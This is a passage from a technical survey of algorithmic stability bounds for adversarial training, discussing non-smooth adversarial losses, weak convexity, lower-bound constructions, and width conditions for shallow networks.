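The example refutes the lemma in the proof, but it affects stability only slightly here. Two runs on either side of zero, at distance $d$, end a shared step at most about $0.1\alpha$ or $d$ apart, whichever is larger. Repeated crossings therefore cannot push them beyond $0.1\alpha$ by this mechanism alone. This limit depends on having only one parameter, so that the gradients have to pull the runs directly towards each other. With many parameters, most of the difference between the gradients can be at right angles to the line between the runs, so little of it pulls them together and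 the effects of successive kinks can add up.

### The attacker's norm decides where the kinks are

The example extends to a linear classifier with a whole vector of weights $\theta$ and score $\langle\theta, x\rangle$. The attacker lowers the score of the correct label as far as the radius allows, which gives

$$h(\theta; z) = \log\big(1 + \exp(-y\langle\theta, x\rangle + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_*)\big).$$

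Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, $\|\theta\|_*$ is the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values $|\theta_i|$. This sum has a kink wherever any weight is zero. Under an $\ell_2$ attack, which limits the Euclidean length of the change, $\|\theta\|_*$ is the Euclidean length of $\theta$, and it has a kink only where all the weights are zero.

The geometry of the attack determines how the worst input changes with the weights $\theta$. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker moves each coordinate of the input by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, so the worst input is a corner of a cube. It stays there while the weights keep their signs, and it jumps by $2\varepsilon$ to a neighbouring corner when one weight changes sign. Under an $\ell_2$ attack, the worst input lies on a sphere and slides along it as $\theta$ changes direction.

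Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, derive smoothness constants for $h$. They assume that $g$ is $\beta$-smooth in $\theta$ and that its gradient in $\theta$ changes by at most $L_z$ times the change in the input. If the worst input moves by at most $C$ times the change in $\theta$, then the gradient of $h$ changes by at most $\beta + C L_z$ times the change in $\theta$. For the $\ell_2$ attack on a linear model, $C$ is $\varepsilon/\theta_{\min}$, where $\theta_{\min}$ is the minimum length allowed for $\theta$.

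| Attack on a linear model | Worst change to the input | Kinks | Smoothness constant elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | $-y\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta_i)$ in each coordinate | wherever a weight is zero | $\beta$, while no weight changes sign |
| $\ell_2$ | $-y\varepsilon\,\theta/\lVert\theta\rVert_2$ | only at $\theta = 0$ | $\beta + \varepsilon L_z/\theta_{\min}$ |

Away from its kinks, the $\ell_\infty$ loss has the same constant as the standard loss. The $\ell_2$ constant is larger everywhere and grows towards the origin. With $\beta = L_z = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the $\ell_2$ constant is $1.1$ for weights of length at least 1 and $11$ for weights of length at least $0.01$. Under the $\ell_2$ attack, training doesn't cross a kink if it stays away from the origin, so the standard stability argument can still work there with the larger constant. Under the $\ell_\infty$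 attack, training crosses a kink each time a weight changes sign, and a model with one weight for each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 weights, each with its own kink.

For deep networks no formula gives the worst input, so Kanai and colleagues study one local maximum and how it moves. If it lies strictly inside the permitted range and the loss curves downwards there at a rate of at least $c$ in every input direction, a small change in $\theta$ moves the maximum by at most $L_z/c$ times the size of that change. The loss at the maximum is then locally smooth, with constant $\beta + L_z^2/c$. They obtain the same constant for a maximum on the edge of an $\ell_2$ ball, where $c$ measures the curvature of the constrained problem. Their method does not cover the edge of an $\ell_\infty$ ball, because it needs two derivatives of the norm, but this does not prove that the loss is non-smooth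 there. If the maximum is at a corner and the loss would rise further in every outward direction, a small enough change in $\theta$ leaves it at that corner.

Kanai and colleagues also note that a loss which is flat in the input has a small $c$, and so a large constant. They suggest that making a network insensitive to its input, a common aim of defences, could make training on $h$ harder. But the suggestion rests on an upper bound, and flattening the loss may well reduce $L_z$ too, which would lower the bound. In one of their plots, a very flat loss is perfectly smooth. The model applies the swish activation, a smooth relative of ReLU with a minimum just below zero, to a weighted sum of two inputs. For a range of weights, the attacker can reach this minimum. The largest loss is the same for all those weights, so $h$ is constant over that range. A line of inputs attains the maximum, but $h$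 has no kink because the parameter gradient is zero at each of them.

An analysis that follows a single local maximum misses jumps between maxima. Kanai and colleagues acknowledge that the loss may have several local maxima and that the attack may use a different one after each update, so $h$ can be non-smooth even under an $\ell_2$ attack. They also conjecture that PGD adds jumps of its own under $\ell_\infty$ because of its projection step. But that step clips each coordinate to an interval, which is a continuous operation. The sign function in the $\ell_\infty$ update is a more likely cause, since it jumps whenever a coordinate of the input gradient passes through zero. Kanai and colleagues conclude that $h$ is non-smooth more often than the standard loss, especially under $\ell_\infty$, and then test a way of smoothing it.

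### Half of smoothness survives

The maximum can create only one type of kink. Suppose that $g$ is $\beta$-smooth in $\theta$ at every permitted input. It then curves downwards at a rate of at most $\beta$, so adding $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, which curves upwards at exactly that rate, makes it convex. The added term does not involve the input, so it passes through the maximum:

$$h(\theta; z) + \frac{\beta}{2}\|\theta\|^2 = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon}\Big[g(\theta; (x', y)) + \frac{\beta}{2}\|\theta\|^2\Big].$$

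The right-hand side is convex because it is a maximum of convex functions. At any point between $u$ and $v$, the value of the largest function is at most the weighted average of its values at $u$ and $v$, and neither of those exceeds the maximum at the same point. A function is $\beta$-weakly convex if adding $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ makes it convex. *Efficient Algorithms for Smooth Minimax Optimization* (2019) and *Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain* (2021) prove that a maximum of smooth functions has this property. If $g$ is convex, $h$ is convex without any added term. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on these two facts.

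A weakly convex function can have a kink like the one in $|\theta|$, where the slope jumps up as $\theta$ increases, but not like the one in $-|\theta|$, where the slope jumps down. Adding a parabola cannot make $-|\theta|$ convex, because every parabola is too flat near its lowest point. At each kink, the local subgradients of $h$ are the gradients at the worst inputs and all their weighted averages. In the logistic example, these subgradients form the interval from $-0.55$ to $-0.45$.

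A function is $\beta$-smooth exactly when both it and its negative are $\beta$-weakly convex. Taking a maximum preserves the first property and can destroy the second. For the distance $\delta_t$ between two runs, with $d$ again the difference between their gradients, weak convexity guarantees that

$$\langle d,\, \theta_t - \theta'_t\rangle \ge -\beta\,\delta_t^2.$$

So the gradients of $h$ can push two runs directly apart no faster than the gradients of a smooth non-convex loss can. But the maximum removes the upper limit on the length of $d$, which also limited how far a step could overshoot.

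### Kinks that training almost never hits

Since $h$ is Lipschitz whenever $g$ is, it has a gradient at almost every $\theta$. The kinks have measure zero, so a randomly chosen $\theta$ lands on one with probability zero. Mądry and colleagues use this argument to set aside the kinks from ReLU and from max-pooling, a layer that outputs the largest of several values. They expect that training will never encounter these kinks.

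That argument is about computing gradients, but stability depends on the difference between the gradients of two runs, which can differ sharply even when neither run is at a kink. In the logistic example, the loss has a gradient at both $-0.0001$ and $0.0001$, yet one step quadruples the distance between the runs. The kink only has to lie between the two runs, and the set of pairs of points on opposite sides of it does not have measure zero.

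How often that happens depends on where the kinks of different examples are. Suppose they are scattered, as with the loss $|\theta - z|$ for random numbers $z$, which has its kink at $z$. If $\rho$ is the density of kinks, the chance that a randomly drawn example has its kink between two nearby runs at distance $\delta$ is about $\rho\delta$. A jump of size $J$ in the gradient adds at most $\alpha J$ to the distance. The expected growth per step is therefore at most about $\alpha\rho J\delta$, the same bound as for a smooth non-convex loss with $\beta = \rho J$. Scattered kinks behave on average like ordinary curvature, and to that extent the objection is right. Even then, a convex loss loses the guarantee that shared steps are non-expansive.

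In a linear model under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, every training example has its kinks in the same places, where some weight is zero, and training is drawn towards them. At the minimum of the adversarial training loss, weight $i$ is exactly zero if the average of $y x_i$ over the training set is smaller in size than $\varepsilon$, where each example counts in proportion to the probability that the model gives its wrong label under attack. The $\ell_1$ penalty in the lasso, a standard regression method, sets weights to zero in the same way. SGD with a fixed step size keeps stepping back and forth across such a point instead of settling on it. For a deep network, the positions of the kinks depend on the example in a more complicated way, and how closely they cluster has to be measured.

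### Networks that already have kinks

ReLU networks often generalise well in standard training despite their kinks, so it may seem arbitrary to blame the maximum. A ReLU can even create a larger kink than the attack does. If the score in the logistic example passes through a ReLU, the standard loss at $x = 1$ is $\log(1 + \exp(-\max(\theta, 0)))$. Its slope jumps from $0$ to $-0.5$ at $\theta = 0$, a change five times as large as the one the attack created in the model without a ReLU.

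The slope also jumps in the more harmful direction, downwards, so gradient steps push the two runs apart. If the runs start at $\pm 0.0001$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the right run moves away by $0.005$ while the left run, where the slope is zero, does not move. The distance grows from $0.0002$ to $0.0052$, compared with $0.0008$ in the adversarial example, and further steps on the same example keep increasing it. Adding the attack to this ReLU model makes the jump slightly smaller, $0.45$ instead of $0.5$, because the attacker shrinks the input on the side where the slope is not zero. The jump is downwards with or without the attack, so neither loss is weakly convex and the guarantee of the previous subsection does not apply.

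These calculations suggest that kinks in the loss explain why adversarial training is harder to analyse than standard training only when $g$ is smooth. In that case, the theorem of Hardt and colleagues covers standard training but not adversarial training. An activation such as swish can make $g$ smooth, but the kinks from the maximum remain, as they do in the logistic example, which has no activation function.

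### Training with one approximate maximiser

Practitioners train on the single input $x_K$ that PGD returns and never compute $h$. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply when the inner maximisation is inexact, but adds that adversarial training seems to work anyway. One might conclude that the kinks of the exact maximum do not affect real training.

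In the logistic example, the point PGD finds jumps when $\theta$ changes sign, as the true maximiser does. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has the opposite sign to $\theta$, so PGD moves the input down when $\theta$ is positive and up when it is negative. With enough steps, it ends at $0.9$ or $1.1$, the same points as the true maximiser. A weaker attack that takes a single step of size $0.025$ from $x = 1$ ends at $0.975$ or $1.025$, and the loss's slope at $\theta = 0$ still jumps, but by $0.025$ instead of $0.1$.

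An inexact attack can also remove the protection that the exact maximum gives. When $\theta$ crosses a kink, the exact maximum always switches to the input with the greater slope, so the slope of $h$ jumps up. If PGD finds the lower of two peaks both before and after the crossing, the slope that training uses jumps down, and the runs move apart as they do at a ReLU kink. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that a version of Danskin's theorem for non-smooth networks still requires at least one truly optimal input, and that a suboptimal one can produce a gradient of zero, which stops training. To deal with local maxima, Mądry and colleagues imagine an attacker confined to a region where the peak that PGD found is the highest. The theorem then holds for that weaker attacker, but the region may change from one update to the next.

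Even a perfect attack may not give a direction that lowers the loss if it returns only one of several worst inputs. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary of Danskin's theorem that a step against a nonzero gradient at any worst input lowers $h$. They showed that $h$ rises along the gradient $v$ and inferred that it falls along $-v$. That inference can fail at a kink, as Cevher's *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning* shows with the counterexample $\max_{-1 \le u \le 1} u\theta = |\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$, the choice $u = 1$ is optimal and has gradient 1, but $|\theta|$ rises whether $\theta$ moves left or right.

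The failure also occurs away from minima. Let the inner function be $2u\theta_1 + \theta_2$ with $u$ between $-1$ and $1$, so that its maximum is $2|\theta_1| + \theta_2$. At the origin, $u = 1$ is again optimal, with gradient $(2, 1)$. A step of size $\alpha$ against this gradient leads to $(-2\alpha, -\alpha)$ and raises the maximum from zero to $3\alpha$. Lowering $\theta_2$ alone would have reduced the maximum. This is a step against $(0, 1)$, the average of the gradients at $u = 1$ and $u = -1$.

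In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023), Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues prove that the corollary is false and that the loss can rise at every learning rate. Their remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), collects several adversarial examples for the same input and looks for the best weighted average of their gradients. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes this as approximating the steepest descent direction from a finite set of attacks. DDi is unnecessary in the logistic example, since both slopes at zero are negative and every gradient step of moderate size lowers $h$. The two runs still separate, so guaranteeing descent does not by itself restore stability.

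It is less certain whether real networks have such ties. Cevher shows that perturbations optimised from different starting points end up at distances bounded away from zero, with similar losses. An exact tie would be a coincidence, but a near tie is enough for a small update to change which of two inputs has the higher loss. If their losses differ by $0.001$ and their parameter gradients by $0.1$ along some direction, moving $\theta$ by about $0.01$ in that direction reverses their order. However, Cevher's plot shows only the distances between perturbations, not the distances between parameter gradients that determine the size of the kink.

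On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi raised robust accuracy faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. They ran this comparison in a setting their theory covers, without ReLU, momentum or batch normalisation (which rescales activations using each batch's statistics). When they used ReLU and batch normalisation, as most practitioners do, PGD performed better, and they write that current theory cannot explain why.

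## Assuming only convexity: the bound for any non-smooth loss

The adversarial loss $h$ can have kinks, but it is convex and $L$-Lipschitz in $\theta$ whenever the standard loss $g$ is. A stability bound for all convex Lipschitz losses, smooth or not, therefore applies to $h$ whatever the attack. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020) proved the first such bound for SGD in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*.

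### Growth with the square root of the number of steps

When two runs draw the same example, the squared distance between them changes by $-2\alpha\,\langle d,\, \theta_t - \theta'_t\rangle + \alpha^2\|d\|^2$, where $d$ is again the difference between their gradients (or subgradients, at a kink). For a smooth loss, co-coercivity lets the first term cancel the second. Convexity gives less. Let $a$ be a subgradient of a convex $f$ at $u$, and $b$ a subgradient at $v$. By definition $f(v) \ge f(u) + \langle a, v - u\rangle$ and $f(u) \ge f(v) + \langle b, u - v\rangle$, and adding these gives $\langle a - b,\, u - v\rangle \ge 0$. The first term therefore never pushes the runs apart, but it may be zero. Since each gradient has length at most $L$, the second term is at most $4\alpha^2L^2$, so

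$$\delta_{t+1}^2 \le \delta_t^2 + 4\alpha^2L^2.$$

The increase applies to the squared distance, so $T$ such steps separate the runs by at most $2L\alpha\sqrt{T}$, not $2L\alpha T$. In the worst case, each step pushes the runs at right angles to the line between them. If the runs are already 1 apart, a sideways push of $0.02$ increases the distance by only $0.0002$.

As in the smooth case, a step that draws the replaced example can lengthen the distance by up to $2\alpha L$, which adds a further $4\alpha L\delta_t$ to the squared distance. Let $k$ be the number of such draws and $\delta$ the largest distance during the run. Summing the increases gives $\delta^2 \le 4\alpha^2L^2T + 4\alpha Lk\,\delta$, and solving this quadratic inequality gives $\delta \le 2L\alpha\sqrt{T} + 4L\alpha k$. The average of $k$ is $T/n$, and therefore

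$$\mathbb{E}\,\delta_T \le 2L\alpha\sqrt{T} + \frac{4L\alpha T}{n}.$$

In the reference setting ($n = 50{,}000$, $T = 10{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.01$, $L = 1$), the new term $2L\alpha\sqrt{T}$ is 2, whereas the whole bound for a smooth convex loss is $0.004$. More training data does not reduce the new term, because it does not depend on $n$.

The average distance is smaller than this when SGD takes fewer steps than there are examples. Most runs in the reference setting never draw the replaced example, so the new term contributes about $0.36$ to the average instead of $2$. This is still about ninety times the smooth bound.

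Bassily and colleagues state their results for $L = 1$ and parameters confined to a ball of radius 1. For SGD with random draws, their constants are slightly larger than those above. No two points in the ball are more than 2 apart, so every upper bound is also capped at 2.

| Algorithm | Upper bound on expected distance | Lower bound, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the whole training set | $4\alpha\sqrt{T} + 4\alpha T/n$ | $\alpha\sqrt{T} + \alpha T/n$ |
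| SGD with random draws | $4\min\{1, T/n\}\,\alpha\sqrt{T} + 4\alpha T/n$ | $\min\{1, T/n\}\,\alpha\sqrt{T} + \alpha T/n$ |
| SGD in a fixed random order | $2\min\{1, T/n\}\,\alpha\sqrt{T} + 4\alpha T/n$ | $\min\{1, T/n\}\,\alpha\sqrt{T} + \alpha T/n$ |

If the step size varies, $\sqrt{\sum_t \alpha_t^2}$ takes the place of $\alpha\sqrt{T}$ in the upper bounds.

### A loss that attains the lower bound

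The lower bounds come from a loss on which every step really does go sideways. It has $D$ parameters, where $D$ is the smaller of $T$ and $1/\alpha^2$, which makes 10,000 in the reference setting. On an ordinary example the loss is

$$\max\{0,\ \theta_1 - \nu,\ \ldots,\ \theta_D - \nu\},$$

and on one special example it is $-(\theta_1 + \cdots + \theta_D)/K$. Here $K$ is very large and the threshold $\nu$ is smaller than $\alpha/K$. One training set contains the special example and $n - 1$ ordinary ones, and the other contains only ordinary ones.

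Both runs start at zero, where the ordinary loss is flat, so the run without the special example never moves. The other run stays at zero until it draws the special example, and that step raises every parameter by $\alpha/K$, just past the threshold. The ordinary loss now has a slope of 1 along whichever parameter is largest, so the next step lowers that parameter by $\alpha$, far below the threshold. Each later step lowers a different parameter, so these steps are at right angles to each other, and after $j$ of them the runs are about $\alpha\sqrt{j}$ apart. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the distance reaches 1 after 10,000 steps.

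After the nudge, the parameters are tied for largest, and in the proof the algorithm may pick any one of them. Giving each parameter a slightly different threshold would remove the ties without changing the outcome, so this instability can occur even if neither run ever lands on a kink.

The construction makes the parameters of the two runs diverge but hardly changes their losses. By the end, every parameter of the moving run is near $-0.01$, where the ordinary loss is zero, as it is for the run that never moved. On the special example, the two runs' losses differ by about $100/K$, which is negligible. The lower bound shows that convexity and the Lipschitz property alone cannot give a better bound on parameter distance, but the construction does not produce a large generalisation gap.

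The lower bound also depends on where training starts. Bassily and colleagues acknowledge that a random starting point would keep the runs away from the region where the kinks cause instability. They considered rotating the loss at random to restore the effect, but found that this gives an uninformative bound. Neural networks start from random weights, so it is an open question whether a similar lower bound holds for them.

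### What the extra term costs

The standard way to run SGD on a convex Lipschitz loss is a single pass, $T = n$, with a step size of $R/(L\sqrt{n})$, where $R$ is the radius of the ball containing the parameters. The new term is then of order $R$ and the bound on the gap is of order $LR$, about as much as the loss can vary over the whole ball. But a classical argument shows that the same procedure comes within order $LR/\sqrt{n}$ of the best possible expected loss. This argument relies on SGD seeing each example only once, so it doesn't require stability.

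Training for several passes does need something like stability, and here the extra term forces very small steps. Set $L = R = 1$. For the standard analysis to bring the training loss within about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its minimum, $\alpha T$ must be at least of order $\sqrt{n}$. To keep the extra term below about $1/\sqrt{n}$, $\alpha\sqrt{T}$ must be at most of that order. Dividing the first condition by the second shows that $T$ must be at least of order $n^2$, and Bassily and colleagues show that no schedule of step sizes avoids this. With 50,000 training examples, $n^2$ is 2.5 billion steps, or 50,000 passes through the data, with a step size of about $9 \times 10^{-8}$. The bound on the gap is then about $0.03$.

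### From convex losses to the adversarial loss

Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, applied the upper bound to $h$. They assume that $g$ is convex and $L$-Lipschitz in $\theta$, that the parameters stay in a ball, and that the attack finds the exact maximum. Under these assumptions adversarial training has parameter stability of order

$$L\sqrt{\sum_t \alpha_t^2} + \frac{L}{n}\sum_t \alpha_t.$$

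Logistic regression on bounded inputs satisfies the conditions on $g$, and so does linear regression if the parameters are bounded too. Xing and colleagues call taking $n^2$ steps impractical and propose adding noise during training instead.

A lower bound takes more work, because $h$ must be the maximum of a differentiable $g$ over an attacker's options, not just any non-smooth function. Xing and colleagues adapt the construction above by storing the thresholds in the input $x$ and using a smoothed version of the maximum of $\theta_i - x_i$ as the standard loss. The attacker lowers one threshold, and the gradient then acts on the matching parameter. At the next step the attacker picks another coordinate, and the distance again grows at order $\alpha\sqrt{T}$.

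They conclude that adversarial training is less stable than standard training on a smooth loss, but the construction does not quite support this comparison. The special example moves each parameter by $\alpha/K$, a total distance of $\alpha\sqrt{D}/K$, and over that distance the gradient of $g$ at a fixed input has to rise from zero to a length of about 1. So $\beta$ must be at least about $K/(\alpha\sqrt{D})$, which is far above $2/\alpha$ because $K$ is much larger than $\sqrt{D}$. The theorem of Hardt and colleagues, which gives the favourable bound for standard training, requires $\beta$ to be at most $2/\alpha$, so at this step size it does not cover standard training on $g$ either.

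Xing and colleagues also allow for an imperfect attack. Let $\Delta$ be the largest distance between the input the attack returns and the nearest exact maximiser, and recall that $L_z$ is how fast the parameter gradient of $g$ changes with the input. Each run's gradient is off by up to $L_z\Delta$ at every step, which adds a term of order $L_z\Delta\,\alpha T$. With $L_z = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, this term is of order 1 in the reference setting. It grows in proportion to $T$, faster than the term from the kinks.

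Their simulations offer little support for this part of the theory. In linear regression, corrupting the attack raised the average gap from $0.0854$ to $0.0877$ with a radius of $0.2$, and from $0.0631$ to $0.0681$ with a radius of $0.4$. The gap had a standard deviation of nearly $0.2$ across 100 repetitions, so differences this small could be chance unless both conditions used the same datasets. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with a one-step attack sometimes had much larger gaps than networks trained with a five-step attack at similar robust training accuracy, but the radius also varied, which makes the cause harder to identify.

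### A bound without the perturbation radius

The main criticism of this bound, from Xiao and colleagues, is that it does not depend on $\varepsilon$. They note that adversarial training with a radius close to zero is almost standard training and generalises well, whereas training with a large radius such as $16/255$ generalises badly, yet the bound is the same in both cases. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the adversarial and standard losses are equal. If $g$ is smooth, the theorem of Hardt and colleagues then gives $0.004$ in the reference setting, but the new term is still 2.

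The radius $\varepsilon$ drops out of the derivation at the step that bounds $\|d\|$ by $2L$. That bound allows the two gradients to point in opposite directions at every shared step, even when the runs are close together and the attacker can hardly change the input. Xiao and colleagues instead keep track of the size of the jump. Their bound shrinks with $\varepsilon$, but its extra term grows with $T$ rather than $\sqrt{T}$. The $\sqrt{T}$ bound cannot explain why the gap widens as the attack gets stronger, because it does not depend on $\varepsilon$. It is still valid, and anyone whose loss meets both sets of assumptions can use whichever bound is lower.

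The bound also does not match the timing of robust overfitting. In the main experiment of Rice and colleagues, robust test error began its late rise only after the step size fell from $0.1$ to $0.01$ at epoch 100. Each step before the cut adds $0.01$ to $\sum_t \alpha_t^2$, and each step after it adds at most $0.0001$. Another hundred epochs would therefore raise the main term of the bound by less than half of one per cent. Their network is not convex, so the theorem does not apply to it, but the mismatch counts against using the theorem even as a loose explanation of their result.

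### Width in place of convexity

The losses of neural networks are not convex, but Xing and colleagues give a bound that does not assume convexity, for step sizes of at most $c/t$. With a perfect attack, it is of order $L(T/n)^{q/(q+1)}$, where $q$ is $c$ times a constant that limits how fast the gradient of $g$ changes. For $q = 1$ and the reference values of $T$ and $n$, this is about $0.45$. The bound is small only if $T$ is much smaller than $n$, which means stopping well before the end of the first pass.

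Zhang, Wang and Arora (2024), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks*, do much better for one kind of network. It has a single layer of $m$ hidden units and classifies inputs into two classes by the sign of

$$f(x) = \sum_{s=1}^{m} a_s\,\phi(\langle w_s, x\rangle).$$

The output weights $a_s$ have size $1/\sqrt{m}$ and stay fixed, so the parameters $\theta$ are the vectors $w_s$, which may have any initial values. The slope of the activation $\phi$ is at most 1 and changes by at most $H$ times the change in its argument. This smoothness condition rules out ReLU but allows smoothed versions of it. The loss is logistic, and every permitted input has norm at most $B$. The attacker may choose from any set of inputs within that limit, and the data may follow any distribution.

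Making such a network wider flattens its curvature without reducing its slope. Each hidden unit contributes a vector of length at most $B/\sqrt{m}$ to the gradient of $f$, and $m$ of these together have a length of at most $B$, whatever the width. Now move the parameters by an amount $v_s$ in each unit. The second derivative of $f$ in that direction has size at most

$$\frac{H}{\sqrt{m}}\sum_{s=1}^{m}\langle v_s, x\rangle^2 \;\le\; \frac{HB^2}{\sqrt{m}}\,\|v\|^2,$$

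which tends to zero as $m$ grows. The logistic loss is a convex function of the score with slope at most 1, so $g$ is $w$-weakly convex with $w = HB^2/\sqrt{m}$. The adversarial loss $h$ is then $w$-weakly convex too.

The earlier derivation now goes through with a small correction. On the shared examples the inner product can be negative, but it is at least $-w\delta_t^2$. If the replaced example is left aside, the recursion becomes

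$$\delta_{t+1}^2 \le (1 + 2\alpha w)\,\delta_t^2 + 4\alpha^2B^2.$$

Over $T$ steps the factor compounds to at most $e^{2\alpha wT}$. This is at most $e^2$ if $\alpha wT \le 1$, that is, if the width satisfies $m \ge H^2B^4(\alpha T)^2$. For smooth non-convex losses in general, the same kind of compounding gave a factor of about $10^{43}$ in the reference setting. A width of 10,000 reduces the factor to about 7 when $H = B = 1$.

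Zhang, Wang and Arora analyse gradient descent on the whole training set, so the replaced example has a weight of $1/n$ in every step. Ignoring the difference between $T$ and $T + 1$, their bound is

$$\delta_T^2 \le e^{1 + 2\alpha wT}\left(4B^2\alpha^2T + \frac{4B^2\alpha^2T^2}{n^2} + 4\tau\alpha T\right).$$

The new quantity $\tau$ measures the quality of the attack as the most by which the loss at the attacked input may fall short of the true maximum. With a perfect attack, the distance is of order $\alpha\sqrt{T} + \alpha T/n$, as in the convex case, but with larger constants. In the reference setting with a width of 10,000, the bound is about 9, and increasing the width cannot bring it below about $3.3$.

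An imperfect attack adds a term of order $\sqrt{\tau\alpha T}$ to the distance. This is more favourable than the corresponding term of Xing and colleagues, because it grows with $\sqrt{T}$ and depends on the attack's error in loss, $\tau$, rather than its error in distance, $\Delta$. If PGD stops at a different peak of the same height, $\Delta$ may be large while $\tau$ is zero. But $\tau$ must be at most $B^2\alpha$ for the attack term to be no larger than the $\alpha\sqrt{T}$ term. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $B = 1$, the attack must come within $0.01$ of the maximum loss, and nobody can check this directly when the network's true maximum is unknown.

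### From stability to robust test loss

For the logistic loss, Zhang, Wang and Arora can improve on multiplying the distance by a Lipschitz constant. The slope of this loss never exceeds the loss itself, so when the loss on an example is low, a small change in the parameters barely affects it. Let $a$ be $B$ times the stability bound. The gap is then at most $a$ times the robust test loss, and if $a < 1$,

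$$\text{robust test loss} \le \frac{\text{robust training loss}}{1 - a},$$

with both losses averaged over training sets. Combining this with a bound on the training loss gives their main result. At the best step of the run, the expected robust test loss is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-a}\left(\mathbb{E}\,\min_\theta\left[\hat h(\theta) + \frac{2\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2}{\alpha T}\right] + \frac{B^2\alpha}{2} + \tau\right),$$

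where $\hat h$ is the average adversarial loss on the training set and $\theta_0$ is the starting point. The minimum is small if some robust network lies close to the start. The result concerns the best step and not the last one because, with a non-smooth loss, the proof cannot guarantee that the training loss keeps falling.

If $\alpha$ is of order $1/(B^2\sqrt{T})$, the width is at least of order $T$, and $T$ is at most of order $n^2$ and $1/\tau^2$, then the test loss at the best step is at most

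$$1.1 \times (\text{robust test loss of any fixed } \theta) + O\!\left(\frac{B^2\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2 + 1}{\sqrt{T}}\right).$$

If there is a robust network within a fixed distance of the starting weights, the test loss can be of order $1/n$ after $n^2$ steps. Zhang, Wang and Arora suggest starting from a pre-trained model. They also cite an earlier proof that robustness conflicts with lazy training, in which the weights barely move from their random starting values, so there may be no robust network close enough to a random start.

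The constants in the proof make the result much weaker at realistic values of $T$. To get the factor down to $1.1$, $B^2\alpha\sqrt{T}$ must be about $0.01$ or less. With $B = 1$ and $T = 10{,}000$, this means a step size of $0.0001$, so $\alpha T = 1$. The penalty for a robust network at distance 1 from the start is then 2, which is more than the total loss of a network that outputs zero for every input ($0.69$). Reducing the penalty to $0.02$ takes 100 million steps of size $10^{-6}$, each of which requires attacking every training image. The attack would also have to come within about a millionth of the maximum loss.

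### The width condition in practice

The required width grows with the square of $\alpha T$. It is 10,000 units in the reference setting with $H = B = 1$, which is feasible. Ordinary training schedules require far wider networks. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Xing and colleagues used batches of 128 images and a step size of $0.1$ for the first 75 epochs, which is about 29,300 steps and makes $\alpha T$ about 2,930. A network with one hidden layer would need about 8.6 million units to satisfy the condition over that period, even with inputs of length at most 1. A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 1 can have a length of up to 55, which multiplies the required width by a further 9 million. Scaling the images down removes this factor, but the same step size then changes the network's output by much less.

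Zhang, Wang and Arora suggest using the condition as a rule for early stopping, in which training a network of given width stops before $\alpha T$ exceeds $\sqrt{m}/(HB^2)$. Under this rule, doubling the width would allow only about 40% more training. They regard the rule as consistent with the experiments of Rice and colleagues. However, the limit marks where the proof stops giving a useful bound, and test loss need not rise there.

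Extra width does not reduce the $\alpha\sqrt{T}$ term. In the CIFAR-10 schedule, $\alpha\sqrt{T}$ reaches about 17 by epoch 75, compared with the $0.01$ required for the test-loss bound. In slides on their paper, Zhang, Wang and Arora note that keeping this term small requires a very small learning rate. The paper also shows that smoothing the adversarial loss with a Moreau envelope removes the term, but each step then involves a harder optimisation problem.

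Their theorem for SGD avoids the term in another way. Every step draws a new example from the source, so training never reuses data. The expected loss on the next example is then the test loss itself, and there is no gap to bound. Under the same width condition, the expected robust test loss at the best step exceeds that of any fixed $\theta$ by at most

$$\frac{\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2}{\alpha T} + \frac{B^2\alpha}{2} + \tau.$$

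In the reference setting with a width of about 10,000, this is $0.015 + \tau$ for a network at distance 1 from the start, while the stability bound for gradient descent with the same $\alpha$ and $T$ is about 9. The kinks add almost nothing to the bound here because the proof tracks the distance from one run to a fixed $\theta$ rather than comparing two runs. But the theorem covers only a single pass through the data, and in the experiments of Rice and colleagues robust overfitting began after about a hundred passes.

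## Approximate smoothness: bounding the jump in the gradient

The bound for general non-smooth losses does not shrink with the perturbation radius $\varepsilon$, because it does not use the fact that an attacker with a small $\varepsilon$ can change the gradient of $h$ only slightly. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) bounds how far that gradient can jump, and Xiao and colleagues used this result to derive a stability bound that depends on $\varepsilon$.

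### The size of the jump

Liu and colleagues assume that the standard loss $g$ is $L$-Lipschitz and $\beta$-smooth in $\theta$ at every input, and that its parameter gradient changes at a limited rate as the input changes:

$$\|\nabla_\theta g(\theta; (x_1, y)) - \nabla_\theta g(\theta; (x_2, y))\| \le L_z\,\|x_1 - x_2\|.$$

The norm on the right is the one that limits the attacker. Under these assumptions, any subgradients $d_1$ of $h$ at $\theta_1$ and $d_2$ of $h$ at $\theta_2$ satisfy

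$$\|d_1 - d_2\| \le \beta\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + 2L_z\varepsilon.$$

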